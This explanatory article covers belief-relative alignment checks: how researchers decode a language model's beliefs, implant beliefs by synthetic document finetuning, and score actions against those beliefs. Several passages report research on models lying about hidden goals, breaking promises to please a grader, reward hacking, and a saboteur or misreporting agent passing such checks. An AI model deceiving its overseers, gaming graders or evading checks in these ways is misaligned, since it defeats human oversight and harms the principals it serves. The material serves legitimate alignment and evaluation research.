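# Testing belief-relative alignment checks on models with implanted beliefs

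## What a belief-relative check is and why it needs models with known beliefs

A belief-relative alignment check tests whether an AI system chose the best available action for its principal, given what the system believed. The principal is the person or body whose wishes the system should serve. These checks are part of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. They compare the system's action with its beliefs, which may be true or false, whereas an accuracy test compares its answer with the facts.

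Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the check depends on a decoder, which is any method that estimates what a model believes from its internal workings or its answers. A decoder can be wrong, and with an ordinary model researchers have no known beliefs to compare its estimates against. They therefore test the decoder and the check first on models in which they have implanted a belief.

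### Motive, knowledge and ability

Two human assistants each advise a client to put her savings into a fund that is about to fail. The loyal assistant has read false reports and thinks the fund is sound. The disloyal assistant knows the fund is failing and recommends it to earn a commission. The advice and the client's loss are the same in both cases, but only the loyal assistant passes a belief-relative check.

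In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or ability. By this definition, a system that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes apples is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Better information would make the system more useful, but not more aligned.

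Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe this as splitting the problem in two, first building an agent that intends to do what a human wants and then making it competent. Solving the first part might avoid the most damaging failures, since the remaining errors would come from mistakes rather than malice. But they point out that researchers lacked a mathematical account of what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and that asking the system does not help because nobody knows whether to trust its answer.

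A belief-relative check measures how much expected value, according to the system's own beliefs, the principal lost because the system didn't take the best available action. This is an imperfect substitute for asking whether the system was trying to help the principal. The check doesn't penalize mistakes caused by false beliefs, but a well-meaning system with true beliefs can still reason badly and choose a worse action. A failed check is therefore evidence about the system's motives only when the decision was simple enough for the system to have found the better action.

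Judging an agent by its own beliefs also matches ordinary thinking about intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to do it by running over the pedestrian, because he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle.

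### Why behaviour alone cannot separate the two assistants

An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so knowing two of them often allows a good guess at the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares language models with animals in this respect. An animal's drives for food, safety and mating are reasonably well known, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer often knows only its actions, not its beliefs or goals.

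Suppose each assistant recommends the fund whenever doing so has a positive expected value on the assistant's own scale.

| | Loyal assistant | Disloyal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fund is sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of recommending it if sound | +10 | +40 |
| Value of recommending it if failing | −30 | −7.5 |
| Expected value of recommending it | 8 − 6 = +2 | 8 − 6 = +2 |

The disloyal assistant thinks the fund is probably failing, and gives the client's loss a quarter of the weight. Each of its values is the loyal assistant's value multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities (0.8/0.2 for a sound fund, 0.2/0.8 for a failing one). The totals agree because this ratio cancels when each value is multiplied by the disloyal assistant's own probability. If the values of every other option are rescaled in the same way, the two assistants agree on every choice, however many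 choices an observer collects. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that this holds generally, since any belief that gives every possibility a nonzero probability fits the same choices once the utilities are rescaled to match. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) starts from the same problem, that even a complete record of an agent's preferences is not enough to identify its belief.

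Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is even harder if the agent may reason poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects them. An agent that serves its client well might have the client's interests as its goal and plan competently, or it might have the opposite goal and always pick the action that this goal ranks last. They argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. Measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, and some empty explanations are simpler than either, such as a goal that rewards exactly what the agent happens to do. Narrowing the options therefore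 requires something beyond the agent's behaviour. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument does not depend on the agent being human.

Weak assumptions can rule out some accounts of what a model believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then once the stated probability is known, the decision should carry no further information about whether the patient is ill. A higher probability should also move choices towards the actions that suit an ill patient. These conditions hold for a wide class of roughly rational agents, whatever they value. Across four medical settings, decisions did carry information missing from the stated probabilities, though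 the gap was small for the strongest models. This kind of test can show that a stated probability is not the belief behind a decision, but it has more trouble confirming that it is, because an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers meets the first condition.

The same difficulty is greater with statements. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, and the other is telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which model is lying.

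Setting a model's belief by experiment removes one of the unknowns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its developer's intentions or pursues the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. Both goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. The team therefore trained two copies of a model on machine-written documents that put the two in conflict. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task. The team tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include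 safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. The conclusion still assumes that the model pursues its goals with some competence, so the doubt raised by Armstrong and Mindermann remains, but this assumes much less than guessing both the belief and the goal.

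### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the choice of theory affects what an experimenter should measure. On the dispositionalist view, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents built on language models, to have a belief is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in suitable ways across many circumstances. Smith and colleagues similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it predicts what it does.

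Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They reason that a language model's behaviour offers thin evidence, since it cannot collect on a bet and may not care about money, whereas researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. They propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

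- Accuracy: what the decoder reads from the state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. Otherwise beliefs could not help to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the reading should survive rewording and respect logic. An earlier decoder did badly here. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations.
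- Uniformity: one method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence on this is mixed, since the internal direction that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output. Researchers can test this by editing the state and seeing whether the output changes as a change of belief would predict.

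The use criterion matters most to a belief-relative check, because a state that plays no part in choosing an action can't be grounds for excusing or condemning it. The accuracy criterion needs some care, because Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs for practical reasons and treat systematically false ones as a later, harder step. Implanted beliefs are often deliberately false, so an experiment that uses them is already at that harder step.

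Experimenters also need a rule for deciding, case by case, whether a model believes a statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the text it is given contains clear evidence for the statement, if it affirms the statement once the experimenters remove some pressure to deny it, or if its training required it to absorb the statement as true. An implanted belief meets the last condition. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, and argue that training a model on a claim does not justify assuming that the model believes it.

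A sceptic can object that language models have only belief-like tendencies that change with the wording of a conversation, and there is good evidence of this instability. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, on five basic facts. Some lines of conversation led models to reverse or suspend their commitments. For example, some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Newer models held out longer. Sokol and colleagues do not conclude that models lack core beliefs, and a model that gives way may only be going along with the user. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, seemed to change what Gemini took itself to be, and that it was very hard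 to talk Gemini out of the idea.

Other results support describing models as having beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, reports that larger models more often pass checks that they answer related questions consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasting social-science experiments. They inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that it amounts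 to belief. They also found, in two models, that about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce before answering.

A belief-relative check needs a state that is present when the model acts and that bears on the action, but it doesn't need a settled theory of belief. Because a model's beliefs can be unstable across conversations, evidence that it holds a belief in one conversation is weak evidence that it held the belief in another. Experimenters therefore have to look for the belief in or near the setting where the model acted.

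### Terms and measures

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its weights, that predicts the next piece of text. Finetuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Experimenters often finetune with an adapter, a small, detachable set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to make a distinction, such as between statements the model treats as true and those it treats as false. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It often gives evidence of what the model believes, but it does not always reflect what drove the answer. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known belief, goal or behaviour so that they can test methods on it.

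Detectors usually output a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Suppose a lie detector flags 80 of 100 lies and 10 of 100 honest answers. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, is 10%. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on lies (80%) and on honest answers (90%), is 85%. Plain accuracy can mislead when lies are rare. If 95% of answers are honest, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

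AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every lie scores higher than every honest answer. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor balanced accuracy if its threshold was set on one kind of material and its scores tend to be higher or lower on another.

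### The order of the test

A test of the check on a model with a known belief has four steps, and the order affects what the results can mean.

1. Implant. Experimenters train the model to treat a chosen proposition as true. Depending on the test, they also train it to speak or act against that belief.
2. Confirm. They gather evidence, separate from the decoder under test, that the belief took hold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, explain the danger of skipping this step. A model finetuned to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Surveying seven families of existing model organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.
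3. Decode. The decoder estimates the belief without access to the answer, and the experimenters compare its estimate with the belief they confirmed. Had they not confirmed it, a miss could mean either a poor decoder or a belief that never formed.
4. Score. The experimenters work out how much the model's action cost the principal under the decoded belief, and repeat the calculation with the confirmed one. If the two results differ, the decoder has distorted the verdict. If they agree and the verdict is still wrong, the fault lies in the scoring, for instance in what it assumes the principal wanted.

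## Scoring an action against a belief

A belief-relative check scores an action by its belief-action gap. If b is the system's belief, a is the action taken, and utility means value to the principal, then:

gap(a, b) = highest expected utility of any available action under b − expected utility of a under b

The gap is zero when the system took the best action available according to its belief, and it can never be negative.

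### A worked example

Suppose an AI system controls a valve at a chemical plant. Opening the valve is worth +10 to the plant's operator if it is safe and −40 if it is not. Waiting is worth 0 either way. If the system believes with probability p that the valve is safe, opening has an expected value of 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40. This is positive when p is above 0.8, so the system should open the valve above that threshold and wait below it.

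Suppose experimenters have implanted a belief of 0.95 that the valve is safe. Opening it is then worth 7.5, so a system that opens the valve has no gap and one that waits has a gap of 7.5. If the decoder misreads the belief as 0.75, the check values opening at −2.5 and wrongly assigns a gap of 2.5 to the system that opened the valve and no gap to the one that waited.

If the decoder had read 0.85, both verdicts would have been the same, although the gap for waiting would have shrunk from 7.5 to 2.5. An error changes the verdict only if it crosses the threshold. Misreading 0.3 as 0.5 is as large an error as misreading 0.95 as 0.75, but it doesn't change the verdict here, because waiting is right at both 0.3 and 0.5. A decoder's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cause a wrong verdict. Experimenters choose the payoffs, so they can set the threshold far from the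 implanted belief to test the scoring, or close to it to make the test harder for the decoder. They will rarely know an implanted belief to two decimal places, which is a good reason to start with the threshold far away.

### The four cases

A testbed needs both true and false beliefs, each paired with actions for and against the principal. The table gives two versions of each case, one for a system that thinks the valve is safe (probability of safe 0.95) and one for a system that thinks it is unsafe (0.05). A belief counts as true here if it favours the actual state. The loss in hindsight is the difference between the best result the system could have got and the result it got.

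| Case | Belief that valve is safe | Valve is in fact | Action | Loss in hindsight | Belief-action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, for the principal | 0.95 | safe | open | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | unsafe | wait | 0 | 0 |
| True belief, against the principal | 0.95 | safe | wait | 10 | 7.5 |
| | 0.05 | unsafe | open | 40 | 37.5 |
| False belief, for the principal | 0.95 | unsafe | open | 40 | 0 |
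| | 0.05 | safe | wait | 10 | 0 |
| False belief, against the principal | 0.95 | unsafe | wait | 0 | 7.5 |
| | 0.05 | safe | open | 0 | 37.5 |

Judging an action by its outcome gives the same verdict as judging it by the system's belief when that belief is true, and the opposite verdict when it is false. Suppose a system wrongly believes that an unsafe valve is safe to open. A loyal system opens it and causes a loss of 40. A disloyal system leaves it closed to deprive the operator of a benefit, and happens to prevent an accident.

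Two of the rows show the same behavior and outcome, in which the system opens an unsafe valve and the operator loses 40. The gap is 37.5 if the system believed the valve was unsafe and 0 if it believed the valve was safe. Lying is the special case in which the action is a statement. Smith and colleagues want a detector to flag a model that says the opposite of what it believes, but not a model that is wrong about an event because its training data ended too early.

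Leaving out some of the cases would let a bad check pass. If every belief in the testbed were true, a check that used only outcomes would get every verdict right. If every system believed the valve was safe, a check could get every verdict right by flagging the systems that waited. With all eight rows in equal numbers, a check that uses only the outcome, only the action, or only whether the belief is true gets half of the verdicts right, which is no better than guessing.

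### Outcome and belief verdicts on a real model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of verdict without implanting any beliefs. The team had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate text mazes shown in full in the prompt. A probe read the model's activations just before it began to reason and estimated whether the model took each cell to be a wall, open space, the goal or its own position. They then worked out the best moves on the true maze and on this decoded map.

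On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right on the decoded map. An outcome check would count every move that was wrong in the true maze as a failure, whereas a belief-relative check would count more than half of them as correct. The share ranged from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in sparse ones. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures may come from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in reaching the goal.

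Another possible explanation is that the probe misread the model. It identified only about 70% of cells correctly. If the decoded map were what the model believed, the model's moves should fit that map better than the true maze, but about 83% were right on the decoded map and about 87% were right in the true maze. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the true maze, depending on its size. Some bad moves will also look right on a faulty map by chance, since there are only four moves to choose from.

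The team suggests that the mismatch arose because they reduced a blurred map to a single most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true maze. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right, so the better fit doesn't confirm this explanation. If the team had implanted a belief, they could have checked the decoded map against it.

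### Separating a bad choice from missing information

The best action under an uncertain belief can still turn out badly. A system that opens the valve at a belief of 0.95 has a 5% chance of doing 40 worse than if it had waited, so its expected regret is 2, even though it chose correctly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, split expected regret into the belief-action gap and the value of perfect information. The value of perfect information is what the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before it chose. For the valve, the split works out as follows:

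| Belief and action | Expected regret | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, open | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.95, wait | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.75, open | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75, wait | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The value of perfect information depends on the belief and the payoffs but not on the action taken, so a check that scored the whole expected regret would penalize systems for being uncertain. Only the gap in expected payoff between the action taken and the best action under the belief measures the choice.

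Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b in a maze of 39 walkable cells, where the model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions. For each one, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately. Probes estimated the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The team combined these estimates into a probability for every possible state of the maze. They also measured the entropy of this decoded belief, which is higher when the probability is spread over more states.

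| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | Held-out states, before reasoning | Held-out states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Across all decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise.

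The probes were much less accurate on states held out of training. They identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, compared with 2.6% by chance. Their top prediction was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. The position was in the prompt throughout, so the decline may mean that this information had become harder to read at that point in the network, rather than that the model had lost it.

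### Whether a blurred belief shrinks the gap by itself

A more diffuse decoded belief can shrink the gap even if the model's conduct doesn't improve. Suppose an agent turns right at a fork where the correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong turn 0. If the decoder gives a probability of 0.95 that the goal is on the left, turning right has an expected value of 0.05 and turning left 0.95, so the gap is 0.90. If another decoder gives 0.60 for the same action, the gap is only 0.20. The value of perfect information rises from 0.05 to 0.40, and expected regret falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

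The maze study shows this pattern, in which the gap falls, the value of information rises, and expected regret falls by less than the gap. More generally, for any given action, the gap under an average of several beliefs is never larger than the average of the gaps under each of them (the gap is a convex function of the belief). But blurring doesn't shrink every gap, because it tends to make bad choices look better and good ones look worse. For example, a system that opens the valve has no gap at a belief of 0.95 and a gap of 15 at 0.5.

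Some of the study's numbers fit this explanation. On held-out states, the gap fell by 0.117 while the value of information rose by 0.088, so about three-quarters of the improvement was matched by an increase in uncertainty. Before reasoning, the gap was 0.316 on held-out states, where the decoded belief was diffuse, and 0.514 on decisions where every probe was correct, where the belief was much sharper. These are different sets of decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

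The main comparison doesn't hold the spread of the belief fixed. To control for spread, one could blur the belief decoded before reasoning until its entropy matched that of the later belief, then recalculate the gap. One could also calculate the gap for randomly chosen moves. If that gap fell by a similar amount, the model's choices would not be the cause of the drop.

The values used in the calculation also changed, because Okcu and colleagues fitted one set to the moves made before reasoning and another to the moves made after it. The two sets may not share a scale. The first predicted 29.2% of held-out moves and the second 45.2%, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. Values that fit the model's moves better will tend to make those moves look better. The team reports that the gap still fell when they varied a setting that controls how sharply choices follow values, but this doesn't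 put the two sets on a common scale. The fall in the gap is therefore weak evidence that reasoning improved the model's choices.

### Whose utilities go into the score

In the maze study, the team inferred values from the model's own behaviour, by looking for values that would make its chosen moves likely, instead of using the principal's values. The study therefore measures whether a model acts consistently with its beliefs and its apparent preferences. A system that consistently sabotaged its principal could have a gap close to zero, because its actions would fit its own goals. A belief-relative check has to use the principal's utilities, or it will pass a competent saboteur.

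The substitution is easy in a maze, because the principal wants the shortest route and a planning program can find it. As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the shortest-route moves instead of the model's moves. In a related experiment in a four-room maze, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's activations evidently carried enough information to rank moves by the principal's goal, even though the model's own moves were much harder to predict from them.

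Outside a maze, experimenters can state the payoffs in the instructions, but they must then check whether the model applies them. Smolin and Wilder tested this by framing the same decision in three ways. For kidney disease, they told the model in one version to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. All three imply the same 20% threshold for an agent that maximizes expected value.

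Of the three models shown in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often used different thresholds for equivalent versions, and in particular required a higher probability before accepting a bet. A weak model can therefore show a gap without being disloyal, because it misapplied the payoffs. These tests used thresholds from 5% to 33.3%, so they don't show how well models would handle the 80% threshold in the valve example.

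### Beliefs that can be decoded but do not control the action

Okcu and colleagues used the model's activations over the last dozen or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reasoning to predict how settled it was on a move, and the predictions were fairly good (rank correlation 0.77). They also edited these activations to test whether the model used what could be decoded from them. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing all of these activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

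Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The team added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched to that move if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

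The activation edits targeted how settled the model was, not where it believed it was, so their failure is weak evidence on what it believed about the maze. Arghal and colleagues tested those beliefs more directly by copying activations between pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the model or the goal. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points their probes read, but copying every layer at once could. The model therefore used the information, but the experiments didn't find a single layer where it controlled the choice. Okcu and colleagues likewise note that their edits don't prove the information was unused.

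A model may fail to act on a correct belief, even when the action is simple. In three decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked it separately. These moves have a positive gap when measured by the principal's goal, but they look like incompetence rather than sabotage. Experimenters should therefore first score an unmodified model on the same decisions, to learn how large a gap ordinary incompetence produces.

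### A test that needs no utility function

All of these scores depend on utilities. The test by Yamin and colleagues compares a model's stated probabilities with decisions it makes in separate conversations and doesn't require utilities, so it can help establish whether a probability is the belief behind the model's decisions before anyone scores those decisions.

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.9 that each of 100 valves is safe, and opens 50 of them. If 0.9 is its real belief in every case, the opened valves should be safe about as often as the shut ones, roughly 45 out of 50 in each group. If 48 of the opened valves and 42 of the others turn out to be safe, the model's choices reflected information missing from its reports. The model's utilities don't affect this reasoning, because they are the same for all 100 valves. Formally, the action and the true state should be independent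 given the belief.

This holds for any agent whose chance of choosing each action depends on the case only through its belief, including agents that choose somewhat randomly or dislike risk. The agent's utilities may depend on the action and the true state, but not on other details of the case. Without that restriction, any pattern of behaviour could be explained by a preference for opening particular valves.

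The other condition, that choices should shift with the belief, is simple to check when there are only two actions. With three or more, an action may become more common and then less common as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore test whether each action can be given a fixed score, representing how much better it is in one state than in the other, so that the average score of the chosen actions never falls as the probability rises. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have produced the same data. A stricter test using only reports and decisions would require the experimenter to assume something about the utilities.

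The team tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each test used 200 cases, repeated five times, and the models could make the diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence condition. To measure the size of the failures, the team checked how much knowing the model's decision, in addition to its stated probability, improved their predictions of the true diagnosis. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% or 6% for the others. Choices clearly shifted with the stated probability in nine combinations. Six more were compatible with this pattern, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

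A model can fail the independence condition without misreporting anything. If it forms a slightly different belief in each conversation, its decisions will reflect information missing from the probability it stated in another conversation. When the team repeated the same question, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adjusting these probabilities to match the true frequencies of disease did not remove the failures, as expected, since rescaling adds no information.

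Smolin and Wilder reduced this noise by inferring each belief from 16 answers instead of one. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decision and diagnosis was below 5% of the condition's overall frequency. This is a different measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They also inferred the belief partly from the decision being tested, which makes the condition easier to meet.

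Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. A disloyal model could also pass, because the test allows any utilities. For example, a model that reliably opened the valves it thought unsafe could satisfy both conditions.

The test also needs many cases in which the true state varies. If experimenters implant one belief about one valve, the true state doesn't vary, so the model's decisions can't correlate with it. They could instead implant a general belief, such as that valves from a certain manufacturer are usually safe, and test the model on many valves.

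## Implanting the belief with synthetic documents

The usual way to implant a belief is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which experimenters train a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all presuppose some proposition P. Suppose P is that valves made by Tarvold, an invented manufacturer, are safe to open during a pressure alarm. The documents are news reports, manuals and forum posts from a world where P is true. They resemble the text from which the model first learned about the real world, and none contains an instruction for the model to believe P or to open a valve.

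### The procedure

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. Describe the world. Experimenters write a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which P is true. For the valves, it might explain the design that keeps them safe, the tests that engineers ran and how plants changed their routines as a result.
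2. Extract key facts. A language model condenses the account into a list of separate claims.
3. Plan the documents. For each key fact, the language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as a safety bulletin or a trade magazine article, and then several specific ideas for each type.
4. Write them. The language model writes several documents for each idea, with the whole universe context in its prompt.
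5. Revise and filter. It then criticizes and rewrites each document, removing unfilled placeholders and any statement that contradicts P.
6. Finetune. The target model trains on the documents by next-token prediction, which adjusts its weights to make each actual next token more likely.

The team usually trained on 40,000 documents, going through them once. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also used 40,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each. They estimated that writing them with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80 per proposition.

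A document's consistency with the universe context matters more than its polish. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the belief, but later found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues rewrote documents to change one feature at a time. They found that whether documents agreed with the universe context and stated its claims directly mattered much more than whether they were realistic. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference.

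They also found that using a wider variety of prompts to generate the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirectly related reasoning. A belief-relative check scores actions, so it needs varied documents even if a repetitive set would be enough for the model to answer direct questions as if P were true.

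Simpler methods did worse in the same study. Models given the false fact in a prompt used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights that seemed to store a fact often changed one consequence of it without producing a coherent belief. Training on synthetic conversations worked about as well as training on documents, as long as the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation. But conversations train the model to assert P as an assistant, so its later assertions of P may reflect a trained habit rather than a belief.

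### Choosing the proposition

The implanted proposition has to affect which action is best, as whether a valve is safe does when the payoffs are suitable. Many of the facts used in SDF research, such as how many countries bid for the 2034 football World Cup, would rarely affect that choice.

SDF also works better when the false fact is plausible. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false facts into four groups: events after the model's training data ended, conceivable events before that date, subtle technical falsehoods, and blatant falsehoods. SDF worked well on most facts in the first three groups, but beliefs in blatant falsehoods were fragile. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but recognized the law as false when comparing accounts of both laws. A belief like this can't serve as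 the known answer in a check, because whether the model holds it depends on how the question arises.

Experimenters can screen propositions before generating any documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked, on most measures. The model's rating of the fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

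A proposition P can also be so plausible that the model already believes it, which leaves the documents little to change. Unmodified models often preferred the false versions of recent events, because the true events were surprising. An invented valve avoids both problems, since the model has read nothing about it. The experimenters also decide whether the valve is safe in their simulated plant, so the same implanted belief can be true in one trial and false in another.

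Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give another reason to prefer new subjects to familiar ones. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as a helpful way to expose those flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning. They next trained it on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave more widely, and Jose and Stastny hoped the implanted belief would prevent this. Instead, the model's misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

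When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can steer later training by adding an association but has trouble overriding an existing one. The proposition they tested was partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to a plain fact about a valve. But it is a reason for caution in any test that trains the model further after implanting the belief.

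The documents should describe the valves but not what AI systems do with them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat can increase or decrease its cheating. Documents in which AI controllers open Tarvold valves could therefore teach the model to open them, regardless of whether it believed they were safe. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues checked every universe context by hand and described only what each authority rewards or prefers.

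### How many documents, and how prominent the fact should be

Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Larger sets helped most with blatant falsehoods. For plausible facts, the team could repeat a smaller set several times without weakening the belief.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report good results from about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens each, again about 20 million tokens in total. They advise generating about five documents, reading them and correcting the prompts before generating the rest. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their data.

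Training on so much text about one subject can make a model bring it up unprompted. After Slocum and colleagues implanted a false history of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, some models mentioned the drug when asked for advice on careers in healthcare policy. The team reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web documents and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. The model learned to produce the material after the tag and mentioned it less often elsewhere.

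These measures can make models too unlikely to recall the fact when it is relevant. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state the fact when asked but often did not use it in coding tasks, so the researchers dropped both the tag and the web text. Recall still stayed low in some settings. Højmark and Scheurer also improved recall by writing documents closer to the task, for example about the programming language used in the test.

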